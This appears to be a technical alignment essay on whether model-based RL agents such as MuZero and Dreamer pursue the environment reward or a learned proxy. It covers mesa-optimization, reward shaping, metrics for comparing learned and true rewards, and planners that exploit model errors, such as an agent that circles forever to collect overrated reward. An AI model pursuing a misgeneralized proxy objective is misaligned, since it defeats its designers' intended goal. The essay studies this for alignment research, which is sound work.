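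| −1 per step | Right to the door | 2 | Left, to the crate |

Training on behaviour alone can't distinguish between the three. Training on reward prediction rules out the last one, which gives −1, −1, −1 where the environment returns 0, 0, 1, but it can't rule out "something red", because that reward is correct on every step the agent has taken. The learned objective therefore remains underdetermined off-distribution, as Hubinger and colleagues predicted.

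Hubinger suggests a possible remedy in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. After comparing the learned objective with the actual reward, the experimenter retrains the agent on the inputs where the two differ most, then repeats the comparison. In the corridor, a blue door would be such an input. The environment's code can supply the correct reward for it, but a person or program has to find the input first. Hubinger also raises the separate question of whether aligning the reward model this way would produce aligned actions.

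Reward prediction does less to prevent pseudo-alignment from another source. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training may favour proxies because they reduce the computation the search needs. For example, humans avoid pain directly, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. MuZero's value head reduces computation in a similar way, by learning which situations tend to lead to reward so that the planner needn't look all the way ahead. The value head could therefore learn a proxy even if the reward head remained accurate.

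### Where the objective sits

Mikulik argues that an agent's policy can't pursue the environment reward, because the policy has no direct access to that reward when it chooses an action. Training uses the reward to adjust the policy between actions. At best, the policy contains an accurate representation of the reward and can pursue that representation.

Byrnes extends this argument to agents with hand-written planners in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). Such an agent certainly plans, because its source code tells it to. But it can't query the environment's reward function about situations it is only imagining, so it has to judge them with estimates learned from past rewards. Byrnes concludes that the agent is generally trying to do something other than maximize the reward signal. He adds that engineers can locate the world model and the value function in the computer's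 memory, even if they can't interpret either.

He illustrates the arrangement with an agent that has desires and a "demon" that edits them. When the actual reward differs from what the agent's desires implied, the demon adjusts the desires to reduce the difference. It doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it relies on simple rules of thumb. The agent and demon maximize reward as a system, while the agent alone pursues its current desires. In a real program, the desires are the learned reward and value estimates, and the demon is the training algorithm.

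The demon acts only when a prediction fails, so the first concept that predicts a reward well tends to keep its place. Byrnes gives the example of a child who learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. The child doesn't come to desire those signals, because there is no prediction error left to assign to them. Likewise, in the corridor, a reward head that first learned to respond to red would have no errors to push it towards doors.

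In a later essay, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes locates the problem in the learned value function. The agent uses this function to judge plans, but the function can be wrong about situations unlike those in training, and inventive plans lead to such situations. The actual reward corrects the function only after the agent has carried out the plan, which may be too late if the plan was to edit the reward function.

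Byrnes's human example is someone who avoids an addictive drug for fear of becoming addicted. The drug would be highly rewarding, but the person's value function assigns a negative value to taking it, and the value function determines what the person does. The example helps explain the idea, but as evidence it depends on Byrnes's theory that the brain runs a model-based reinforcement learning algorithm, which he calls a conjecture.

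The later essay uses "value function", "reward model" and "critic" interchangeably. For the agents discussed here, it is better to distinguish reward from value, and Byrnes's earlier essay gives one reason. If the predicted value suddenly drops along an imagined path, the agent may expect to collect a reward at that step, leaving less still to come, or its value estimates may be inconsistent. A separate reward estimate helps to show which explanation is right. The search in Atari MuZero or TD-MPC2 maximizes a combination of the reward and value estimates, so neither estimate alone is the search's objective.

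### Do tree-search agents optimize reward?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents generally will not aim at reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and, when choosing between reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, reliably prefers the reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent is rewarded for putting away trash, training strengthens its habits of recognizing and collecting trash, and the agent need not form a goal about the reward itself.

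Turner added a note in 2023 to clarify that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly toward higher return. Turner also accepts in the essay that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to plan for maximum reward, is a reward maximizer.

Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, objected to treating tree-search agents as an awkward exception when they are among the most important cases. The dispute centred on AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which plays Go, chess and shogi and searches using the actual rules of the game. Branwen argued that a long enough search would cover the whole game tree and score every ending with its true result, so errors in the value network would no longer affect the outcome of the search. Branwen saw the network as only a cache that saves the search from repeating work, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what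 the function computes.

Branwen also described how Go and chess programs with this kind of search give up territory or pieces to secure a win when ahead and take large risks when behind. They do this because the search counts only wins and losses. This is good evidence that they aim to win rather than to capture pieces or win by a large margin. But it doesn't show that the search is responsible, because a value network trained on wins and losses could produce the same preference.

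Turner replied that he would agree if most of AlphaZero's optimization came from searching directly on the reward, but he denies that it does. AlphaZero learns a value network from game results and uses it to score positions where the search stops. He thinks the whole system may therefore optimize something that correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces "or something stranger".

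We can test both arguments in the altered corridor, with the blue door on the right and the red crate on the left. Suppose the value head learned to value red things and assigns values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 to squares 1, 2 and 3. The agent is on square 2 and γ = 0.9.

- **Searching one step with the true rules.** Going left scores 0.9 · 1 = 0.9 and going right scores 0.9 · 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent goes left.
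- **Searching two steps with the true rules.** The search now finds that the crate gives 0 and the door gives 1. The best path that starts by going right scores 0.9, and the best path that starts by going left scores 0.729, so the agent goes right.
- **Searching any number of steps with a reward head that also values red.** Going left scores 0.9 and going right scores 0.729, so the agent always goes left.

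The first two cases are versions of AlphaZero. Turner is right about the short search and Branwen about the long one. Real chess searches are closer to the short one. From a position with 30 legal moves, there are about 900 ways to play the next two moves, and MuZero's 800 simulations in board games can't cover all of those. The simulations follow a few promising lines much further, but usually have to rely on the value head where they stop.

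Branwen's argument about convergence doesn't apply to MuZero, the third case. A longer search reduces the influence of the value head, but it converges on the best plan according to the learned model and learned reward. If those are wrong, searching longer won't correct them. The board-game version of MuZero doesn't have the true result of imagined games, so its value head scores even their final positions.

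Branwen's other point was that the value network learns its estimates from the reward signal, so the system eventually corrects its errors. That is reasonable while training continues and the agent keeps encountering situations where its estimates are wrong, but less convincing for a frozen agent in new surroundings. The cache comparison has a similar weakness, because a cache only returns answers that the function has already computed, while a network also has to estimate values for positions that nobody has searched.

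Another participant cited attacks on KataGo, a strong Go program, as evidence that value estimates can be badly wrong even in Go. Branwen answered that model-free agents tend to be even more vulnerable. That may be a reason to prefer search, but it doesn't show that search removes the errors.

### A second search inside the learned parts

Even if engineers wrote the planner, the networks it calls might contain searches of their own, because they are trained by gradient descent, the process that might produce mesa-optimizers. A reward or value head that contained a search could have an objective that doesn't appear in the planner's code.

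Byrnes can't rule out that training would produce a second planner inside the agent, but he thinks it unlikely. The agent already has a planner, so he sees no reason training would produce another. He also doubts that a single pass through a network like AlphaGo's could carry out something so complicated. He expects engineers to design a world model so that training searches efficiently among possible models of the world. Searching among arbitrary programs until one happened to contain a complete planning agent would be extremely inefficient.

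In response to one objection, Byrnes conceded that a value network trained to predict the outcomes of games played with tree search would predict them better if it did some search itself. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to MuZero's policy network, which is trained to predict the share of visits that each move received in the search. A researcher who co-wrote the mesa-optimization paper suspected that AlphaZero's policy network already did some search, and thought it would have to do more to match the full system.

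Hubinger and colleagues also expected a built-in search to reduce the benefit of a learned one. Their own toy model doesn't quite support this. They imagine a training process that can apply a total amount of optimization P across N different environments, each of which needs its own policy. Finding a network that can itself do an amount x of optimization costs f(x), and the rest of the effort is spread over the environments. Each environment then benefits from

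(P − f(x)) / N + x

If f rises ever more steeply and P is large enough, the best x is the one where f′(x) = N, so more varied environments favour more learned search. A hand-written planner that contributes a further amount h in every environment adds h to the expression but leaves the best x unchanged. The planner reduces the incentive for learned search only if extra search brings diminishing returns, or if training stops once performance is good enough. Both are plausible, but they are additional assumptions.

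Dreamer is a special case because its policy network learns from imagined returns, so it is trained on the learned reward just as an ordinary model-free agent is trained on the environment reward. If that network learned to search, it would be a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, with the imagined return as its base objective. Its mesa-objective could then differ from the learned reward, which could itself differ from the environment reward. Checking the reward head would detect only the mismatch between the learned reward and the environment reward.

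### Four properties

The term "mesa-optimizer" combines several properties that these agents have to different degrees:

- **Search.** The agent compares possible plans when it acts.
- **Explicit objective.** A number that the search maximizes exists somewhere in the program.
- **Learned objective.** Training determines how the agent calculates that number.
- **Selection by behaviour alone.** Training affects the objective only through the actions it leads to.

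The standard mesa-optimizer has all four, and training also produced its search. The agents score as follows.

| Agent | Search | Explicit objective | Learned objective | Selection by behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | Yes | Partly; the reward map also has to represent obstacles | Yes | Yes |
| TreeQN | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; the loss penalizes wrong values and rewards |
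| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Partly; finished games get their true result | No; the value network predicts results |
| MuZero and EfficientZero, Atari | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; the heads predict rewards and returns |
| MuZero, board games | Yes | Yes, in the value head | Yes | No; the value head predicts results |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; the heads predict rewards and returns |
| DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 | None built in when acting | During training only | Yes | No for the reward head, yes for the policy network |

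No agent in the table has all four properties without qualification. The value iteration network comes closest, but its reward map is hard to compare with the environment reward because training never fits the map to observed rewards. Atari MuZero's reward head is much easier to check because it learned from those rewards. TreeQN could serve as an intermediate case. Setting the weight η on its reward loss to zero would let its learned rewards drift from the observed ones, although the Q-learning loss would still constrain the totals.

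The table also helps show which disagreements are about words. People can agree on every entry in TreeQN's row and still disagree about whether it is a mesa-optimizer, because they differ only on whether the term requires the search to have arisen through training.

Part of the dispute over reward is about terminology too. A commenter on *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* pointed out that "RL agent" can mean an agent that reinforcement learning produced or an agent that maximizes reward, and proposed separate names for the two. Chris van Merwijk, another author of the mesa-optimization paper, made a similar point in the comments on Turner's essay. He asked what would change if one called the reward function an objective while agreeing that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations in the model, and he saw only a difference in terminology. Turner maintained that calling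 reward an objective communicates the wrong idea.

*Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) adds a distinction between learning from feedback and choosing actions. Once its training has ended, an agent only chooses actions, while people do both at once. Much of what Branwen says about reward correcting the value network describes learning, whereas Turner asks what the trained system optimizes when it chooses actions.

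Other disagreements are about facts and would remain even if everyone used the same words. One is between Branwen and Turner, who differ on how much of AlphaZero's performance comes from its search. Experimenters can study this by shortening or removing the search. Another is whether the value and policy networks contain searches of their own. The most important question for using these agents as stand-ins is whether a reward head trained on accurate rewards makes the same mistakes in new situations as an objective selected only for good behaviour.

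## What training determines about the learned reward, and how to compare it with the environment's

The training loss largely determines how a learned reward can differ from the environment reward, and only some of those differences affect what the agent does.

An environment with two states, A and B, is enough to show most of the possibilities. In A, the agent can choose "stop", which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, or "go", which gives no reward and leads to B. In B, it can only choose "exit", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the value of "go" is 0.9 · 1 = 0.9, so the agent should go.

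### What each kind of training leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far different kinds of data determine a reward function. They assume unlimited data, so more training can't remove the ambiguity they identify.

Regression on observed rewards, which Atari MuZero, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 use, constrains the learned reward more than the other training methods do. A reward head that fits the recorded steps perfectly gives 0.5 for "stop", 0 for "go" and 1 for "exit", but it can give any number for a step that is missing from the data.

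Episode returns determine the learned reward less fully. A reward head trained only to match the total for episodes starting in A could give 0.9 for "go" and 0 for "exit", because 0.9 + 0.9 · 0 equals 0 + 0.9 · 1. MuZero is in roughly this situation in board games.

A policy loss depends only on the agent's choices. If the agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(β · Q), and β is known, then those probabilities determine the differences between the Q values in each state. Skalse and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a particular kind of change called potential-based shaping. If actions have random outcomes, the probabilities also don't determine how the reward is split between those outcomes. In a value iteration network, they don't determine the scale of the reward either, because the last layer can rescale the Q values.

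Data that shows only which actions are best is the least informative. With such data, the learned reward for "stop" in the example could be anything below 0.9, including −100. This may not matter until the environment changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an imagined agent that can reach three states and has learned to prefer the worst to the second best. It behaves perfectly as long as it can reach the best state. If that state becomes unreachable, it goes to the worst.

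### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards one can add without changing the optimal policy. Their answer was rewards of the form

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the *potential*, is any function that assigns a number to each state and 0 to the end of an episode. They also proved that any other addition to the reward can make the agent choose a worse policy in some environment.

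The additions cancel along a path. If the path runs from s₀ to s_T, they sum to

γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When the episode ends, the first term is 0. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every plan that starts in s₀, so the plans keep their order. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, shows that under any policy, the value of every state falls by that state's potential.

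In the example, let Φ be 1 at B and 0 at A. Entering B now gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 · 1 − 0 = 0.9, and exiting gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Stopping still gives 0.5, and going to B is still worth 0.9, so the choice at A is the same even though two of the three rewards have changed.

This guarantee assumes that the planner follows each plan to its end. A planner like PlaNet, which adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps, keeps the term γᵀ · Φ(s_T) in its total, and this term can differ between plans. If such a planner looks only one step ahead from A, it stops under the environment reward, because 0.5 is more than 0, but goes under the shaped reward, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. The shaping helps in this case, and engineers sometimes add it for this reason.

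A planner that also uses a value head needs the same shaping in both heads. If the reward head is shaped but the value head has learned B's true value of 1, the planner scores "go" at 0.9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8, counting the same reward twice. If stopping gave a reward of 1.2, the agent would wrongly go. Shaping in the reward head can therefore cause errors in Atari MuZero and TD-MPC2, whose value heads learn from observed rewards. Training the reward head by regression discourages this shaping on recorded steps.

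### Correct values from the wrong model

An agent can also compute correct values from a model that is wrong about both rewards and transitions. For example, a model might predict that "go" gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode immediately. The agent then correctly values "go" at 0.9, even though in the environment "go" gives no reward and doesn't end the episode.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give conditions under which such models are good enough for planning. They start from the Bellman operator of a policy π, which takes any function v of the state and returns

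T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

with the action a chosen by π. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if this update gives the same result in the model as in the environment for every policy and function in the two sets. It is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same value function in the model as in the environment.

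In the example, the environment's update for "go" at A gives 0.9 · v(B), while the model's gives 0.9. These agree only if v(B) = 1, which is the true value of B. The model is therefore proper value equivalent, but it isn't value equivalent for functions that give B some other value.

Requiring value equivalence for all policies and all functions leaves only one model, the environment itself, whereas proper value equivalence usually leaves many, even for all policies. Grimm and colleagues prove that proper value equivalence is enough for planning, because if a model gives the right values for every deterministic policy, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

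The rewards in such a model are only right when used with its own transitions. If a researcher combined the model's 0.9 for "go" with the environment's real transitions, the path through B would appear to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8. The learned reward would look badly wrong even though the agent's values were correct.

For MuZero, Grimm and colleagues prove that

C · E[MuZero's loss] ≥ (proper value equivalence error for π)²

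where π is the policy that MuZero follows while collecting data and C is a positive constant. Lowering the loss therefore lowers a limit on how far the model can be from giving π its correct value. The proof uses a simplified loss with squared errors. It also assumes that the value head's largest error isn't too far above its typical error in the states that π visits.

The result covers only one policy, but the planning guarantee requires it to hold for every deterministic policy. Suppose that B also has an action "back", which returns to A and gives no reward. A planner might consider the policy that alternates between "go" and "back". This policy gets a total reward of 0, but the model in which "go" ends the episode assigns it 0.9, even though that model is still right about the policy that exits.

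MuZero's loss rules out this particular model once "go" is in the data, because the loss includes the reward error, and predicting 0.9 instead of 0 gives a squared error of 0.81. The loss gives no such protection off the recorded steps. Grimm and colleagues tried to widen the coverage by storing MuZero's past policies and training the model to predict those policies' values correctly too. This gave a small but significant improvement in the median score across 57 Atari games.

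*λ-models* (2023) proves that learning the model and value function together, as MuZero does, gives a biased solution when outcomes are random, even if the network could represent the environment exactly. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to a family of such losses and proposes corrections. Part of a mismatch between the learned reward and the environment's could therefore come from the loss itself rather than from too little data.

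### Why planners find the errors

Now suppose the agent has learned the shaped reward, and no recorded episode contains the step from B back to A. Correct shaping gives this step a reward of 0 + 0.9 · 0 − 1 = −1. This cancels the 0.9 for entering B, since 0.9 + 0.9 · (−1) = 0, so moving back and forth between A and B is worth nothing.

Training never had a reason to teach the agent that −1. If the learned reward for "back" is 0 instead, circling appears to be worth

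0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74

and the agent circles forever, earning 0. Oddly, 0 is exactly what the environment pays for this step. The mistake is that the number doesn't fit the shaping of the other rewards, so a check of this step alone would find nothing wrong.

Regression on observed rewards prevents this mistake but not the general problem. Suppose the reward head is exactly right about "stop", "go" and "exit", but predicts a reward of e for the unseen "back". Circling then appears to be worth 0.9e / 0.19, which exceeds the 0.9 for exiting whenever e is above 0.19. If e is 0.3, circling appears to be worth 1.42, so the agent circles and again earns nothing.

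The error would not have affected an agent that never considered "back". The planner finds it because it compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted return, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The plan with the highest prediction will still be overrated, on average by about 1.5 standard deviations if there are 10 plans and 3.2 if there are 1,000. Real plans share steps, so their errors aren't independent, but a wider search still tends to find larger overestimates.

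Circling has happened in practice. Klassen's slides cite a 1998 experiment in which an agent was trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The experimenters wrote the reward themselves, and it rewarded riding towards the goal but didn't penalize riding away, so the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how this happens within a single search. They used released world models that predict latent states from images, and a planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 best and samples again around them. The planner minimizes the predicted distance to a goal image, so the errors are in the predicted states rather than in a learned reward. They executed the current plan after every round. In a task that involved passing through a door in a wall, the success rate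 peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept falling.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some misranking is nearly unavoidable. If two reward functions each distinguish between at least some policies but don't rank all policies in the same order, then any sufficiently rich set of policies contains a pair that they rank in opposite orders. The same holds for two transition models. The theorem doesn't show that a planner will find such a pair, or that the mistake will be large.

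The paper also gives a limit on the damage from wrong transitions. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the model puts at most 1% of the probability on wrong outcomes at any step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. The formula then guarantees that if the model and the environment rank two policies in opposite orders, the gap between the policies' returns is at most about 0.83 in at least one of the two rankings. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 50 out of 100, which is a weak guarantee, and DreamerV3 uses an even higher discount factor.

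### Ways of scoring a learned reward

The simplest score is the raw error, such as the root mean squared difference between learned and environment rewards. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that this score can mislead. Multiplying a reward function by 100 creates a large error without changing any preference. The error between a reward function that is close to zero everywhere and its negative is small, even though the two imply opposite preferences.

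Another approach is to plot each episode's return under the learned reward against its return under the environment reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, if all episodes start in the same state, scaling and shaping the reward correspond exactly to multiplying returns by a positive number and adding a constant. If the two rewards differ only in these harmless ways, the points then fall on a rising straight line.

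The plot can be misleading when episodes start in different states. In the example, the two episodes from A have the same returns under the shaped reward as under the environment reward, 0.5 and 0.9, so the correlation is 1. Adding an episode that starts in B, where the shaped return is 0 and the environment return is 1, lowers the correlation to −0.25, although the shaping is harmless. The plot also can't show the effect of circling unless it includes an episode that circles.

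EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced, removes shaping before comparing. It replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γ · R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ · R(S, A, S′) ]

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. If someone shapes R, the changes in these terms cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of steps, and reports √((1 − ρ) / 2). The result is 0 for reward functions that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites. A small distance also limits how much return the agent can lose by optimizing the learned reward, provided that the chosen steps cover those that the optimal policies take.

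EPIC is awkward to apply to video games. It draws S and S′ separately, so it requires rewards for transitions between unrelated states, but a game returns rewards only for transitions it can carry out.

STARC distances use real transitions instead. One version fixes a policy π and replaces each reward with

c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) − V^π(s) + γ · V^π(s′) ]

This is the *advantage* of the action, or how much better it is than what π does on average. Dividing by the size of c(R) removes the scale, and the STARC distance is the size of the difference that remains between the two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. For other pairs, the worst possible loss of return, relative to the range of returns in the environment, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance.

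Finally, a researcher can find the best plan under the learned reward and measure its *true return*, the return it earns from the environment. This directly measures what most people care about, but finding the best plan can take a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the search rather than the learned reward. A good result is also weak evidence about other environments. A learned reward can do well on this test even if it ranks the worst plan second, and the planner would then choose that plan wherever the best one is unavailable.

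The table shows the raw error, STARC distance and true return for the example, with "back" available in B and every episode starting in A. The raw error weights the four steps equally. For STARC, π chooses at random between the two actions in each state, and the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

| Learned reward | Stop, go, exit, back | Raw error | STARC distance | True return of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
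| Environment reward, doubled | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Correct shaping | 0.5, 0.9, 0, −1 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shaping with 0 for "back" | 0.5, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Exact except for "back" | 0.5, 0, 1, 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0 |

Raw error is highest for correct shaping, which does no harm, and lowest for a reward function that makes the agent circle forever. The error in the last row would be 0 if it were measured only on the recorded steps.

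The STARC distance of 1.68 comes from the advantages in B. Under the environment reward, exiting has an advantage of 0.23 and going back has −0.23. The faulty shaping reverses the signs, giving −0.39 for exiting and 0.39 for going back. STARC can also detect errors that don't affect the best plan. If the last row had 0.15 for "back" instead of 0.3, the agent would still exit and earn 0.9, but the distance would be 0.39 because the learned reward would misrank some suboptimal policies.

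In a larger test, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states. STARC distances correlated more strongly with the loss of return (0.86) than EPIC distances did (0.78). In a simulated robot-arm task, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples, and a reward that differed from the original only by shaping got a distance of about 0.90 instead of 0. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected order, so a sampled STARC distance seems more useful for ranking several learned rewards than for judging one.

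None of these scores can detect an error on steps that the researcher leaves out of the comparison. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward function called Mirage, which matched the true reward in a maze except near one rarely visited spot, where it was larger than at the goal. EPIC gave a distance of 0.00005 on steps from an expert that went straight to the goal, and 0.397 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

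Raw error is a reasonable first measure for a reward head trained by regression, because the loss fixes both the scale and the shaping of the reward on recorded steps. The error on steps in the planner's preferred plans should be reported separately. Raw error means little for a value iteration network, and even STARC can mislead when the reward map also represents obstacles. In that case, the true return of the plans is a safer measure, since it tests the map together with the network's own transitions.

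### The reward implied by a value head

In board games, MuZero has no trained reward head to check, but one can work backwards from its value head. If V is the value function of the policy that the agent follows, and outcomes aren't random, then V(s) = r + γ · V(s′), so the reward is

r = V(s) − γ · V(s′)

In the example, this *implied reward* is correct for the actions the best policy takes. With values of 0.9 at A and 1 at B, the implied reward is 0.9 − 0.9 · 1 = 0 for "go" and 1 − 0 = 1 for "exit".

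For other actions, the formula's reward is too high. It gives 0.9 for "stop", whose true reward is 0.5, and 1 − 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.19 for "back", whose true reward is 0. These rewards would make each action as good as the best one. An agent with a value for every action, like TD-MPC2, avoids this problem because Q(s, a) − γ · V(s′) gives the right reward even for actions that the policy would never take. Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved that Q values determine the expected reward of every action.

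Small errors in the values can make the implied reward wrong by more than the size of the real reward. With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, if an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, its state has a value of about 333. If the value head is wrong by 1% in one state and right in the next, the implied reward is wrong by about 3.3, more than three times the real one. Errors that are similar in neighbouring states mostly cancel, so averages over many steps are more reliable than single steps.

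Suppose a chess agent's predicted value for its own side regularly dropped by 0.1 when it captured a piece, after allowing for how well it played. The implied reward for capturing would be 0.1, even though the rules give no reward for it. Like any sudden drop in predicted value, this could mean that the agent had learned a reward for captures or just that it was too optimistic in positions where a capture was available. Under either explanation, the agent would make the same plans until it met positions where capturing a piece didn't help it win.

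### Imagined states that match no real one

All these comparisons need a learned reward and an environment reward for the same situation. Getting both is easy for recorded observations, because the environment's reward was recorded with them.

Plans consist mostly of predicted latent states, which may not correspond to any situation in the environment. Grimm and colleagues trained models of a small four-room grid to be proper value equivalent for all policies. In one of these models, the optimal policy made many diagonal moves, which the grid doesn't allow. The model's errors canceled out, so its values were right, but the environment has no reward to compare with the learned reward for a diagonal move.

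A predicted state can also look real and still be wrong. Tian and colleagues examined failed plans and found that the predicted final states were nearly always as close to the training data as real images were. Standard methods for detecting unusual inputs did little better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones. Dreamer can decode a latent state into a picture, but a clear picture of the goal doesn't show that the actions lead there either.

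Tian and colleagues had more success checking whether the predicted states fit the actions. They trained a small network to infer the action taken between two consecutive states. The planner then penalized plans whose actions differed from the ones this network inferred from the predicted states. In the task with the wall, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model.

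If the environment is a simulator, a researcher can instead start it from the same state, carry out the planned actions and compare each predicted reward with the real one. The difference combines errors in the reward head with errors in the predicted states, so the two need to be measured separately. For example, in the model where "go" ends the episode, the first predicted reward is 0.9 and the real one is 0. On the next step the environment gives a reward of 1 for "exit", for which the model has no prediction.

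## Measurements of predicted reward against actual reward

Some studies of MuZero and Dreamer agents report small gaps between predicted and actual rewards, and others report very large ones. But the studies tested different actions over different numbers of steps, and some didn't compare the same situations.

### MuZero's predictions several steps ahead

The most thorough measurements for MuZero come from He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent at several points in its training. For a given state and sequence of h actions, they calculated

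error = | Σ γᵏ r_k − Σ γᵏ r̂_k |, for k from 0 to h − 1

where r_k is the environment reward at step k and r̂_k is the reward that MuZero predicts for that step without seeing any new observations. The formula has no value term, so it tests the reward head and the predicted latent states together. It leaves out the value head, which could cancel the error or make it larger in an actual search.

He et al. first tested the models on the actions each agent would normally take. They looked up to 10 steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, which is as far as the models had learned to predict. In all three environments, errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their data. This test is fairly lenient, because it averages errors over the policy's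 possible action sequences before taking the absolute value. If two equally likely sequences have errors of +0.5 and −0.5, the error for the policy is 0.

The next experiment covered every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. Cart Pole has two available actions, so there are 256 sequences from each state. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be. This held in every environment and at every stage of training that He and colleagues examined.

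No sensible agent would choose many of those sequences, so He and colleagues also used each saved model to evaluate the same agent's policies from earlier and later in training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. Such errors can keep a planner from finding a better policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because rewards hardly differ between policies over only five steps.

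These results don't show that MuZero learned the wrong reward. Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so an error in the total reward probably means the model was wrong about when the pole would fall. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable, and the starting states came from the agents' own play. He et al. warn against applying their conclusions directly to agents with additional losses, such as EfficientZero.

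### Separating reward errors from errors in predicted states

To find out where an error comes from, a researcher can run the reward head twice for each step, on the imagined latent state ẑ_k and on the encoding z_k of what the environment actually showed. The total error then splits into two parts:

r̂(ẑ_k) − r_k = [ r̂(z_k) − r_k ] + [ r̂(ẑ_k) − r̂(z_k) ]

The first bracket is the reward head's error about the real situation, and the second is the error caused by imagining the wrong situation. He et al. measured only the combined effect. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves an upper bound on reward error with the same two parts. It also points out that a reward head with small errors on single steps can still give bad estimates late in a long imagined path.

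Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend the split to whole returns. If J is a policy's discounted return in the environment and Ĵ is its return in the learned model, then

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) ]

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in the predicted reward and the predicted state. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how sharply the next state, the reward and the policy's action, respectively, can change with their inputs. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_f = L_π = 0.5, the formula multiplies the reward error by 10 and the state error by about 42. State errors get the larger multiplier because they carry over into later steps.

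The result assumes that outcomes aren't random and that γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. At DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, the constants can allow the distance between two nearby states to grow by at most about 0.3% per step. Many control tasks would break that condition. For example, small differences in a pole's angle grow quickly once the pole starts to fall.

Timor and colleagues checked the formula on 525 artificial problems, and it held in all of them. But the limit it gave was usually very loose, with a median of about 286 times the actual gap in one group of problems and 29 times in the other. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how errors combine than for estimating the gap in a particular agent.

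Timor and colleagues also measured how quickly errors in predicted rewards and states shrink with more data. They generated an environment from random neural networks and trained other networks to predict its rewards and next states. The squared reward error fell in proportion to N^−0.96, where N is the number of samples, and the squared state error in proportion to N^−0.11. Ten times as much data would therefore cut the squared reward error by about 89% but the squared state error by only about 22%. They suggest that the reward error falls faster because a reward is a single number, whereas a state consists of many.

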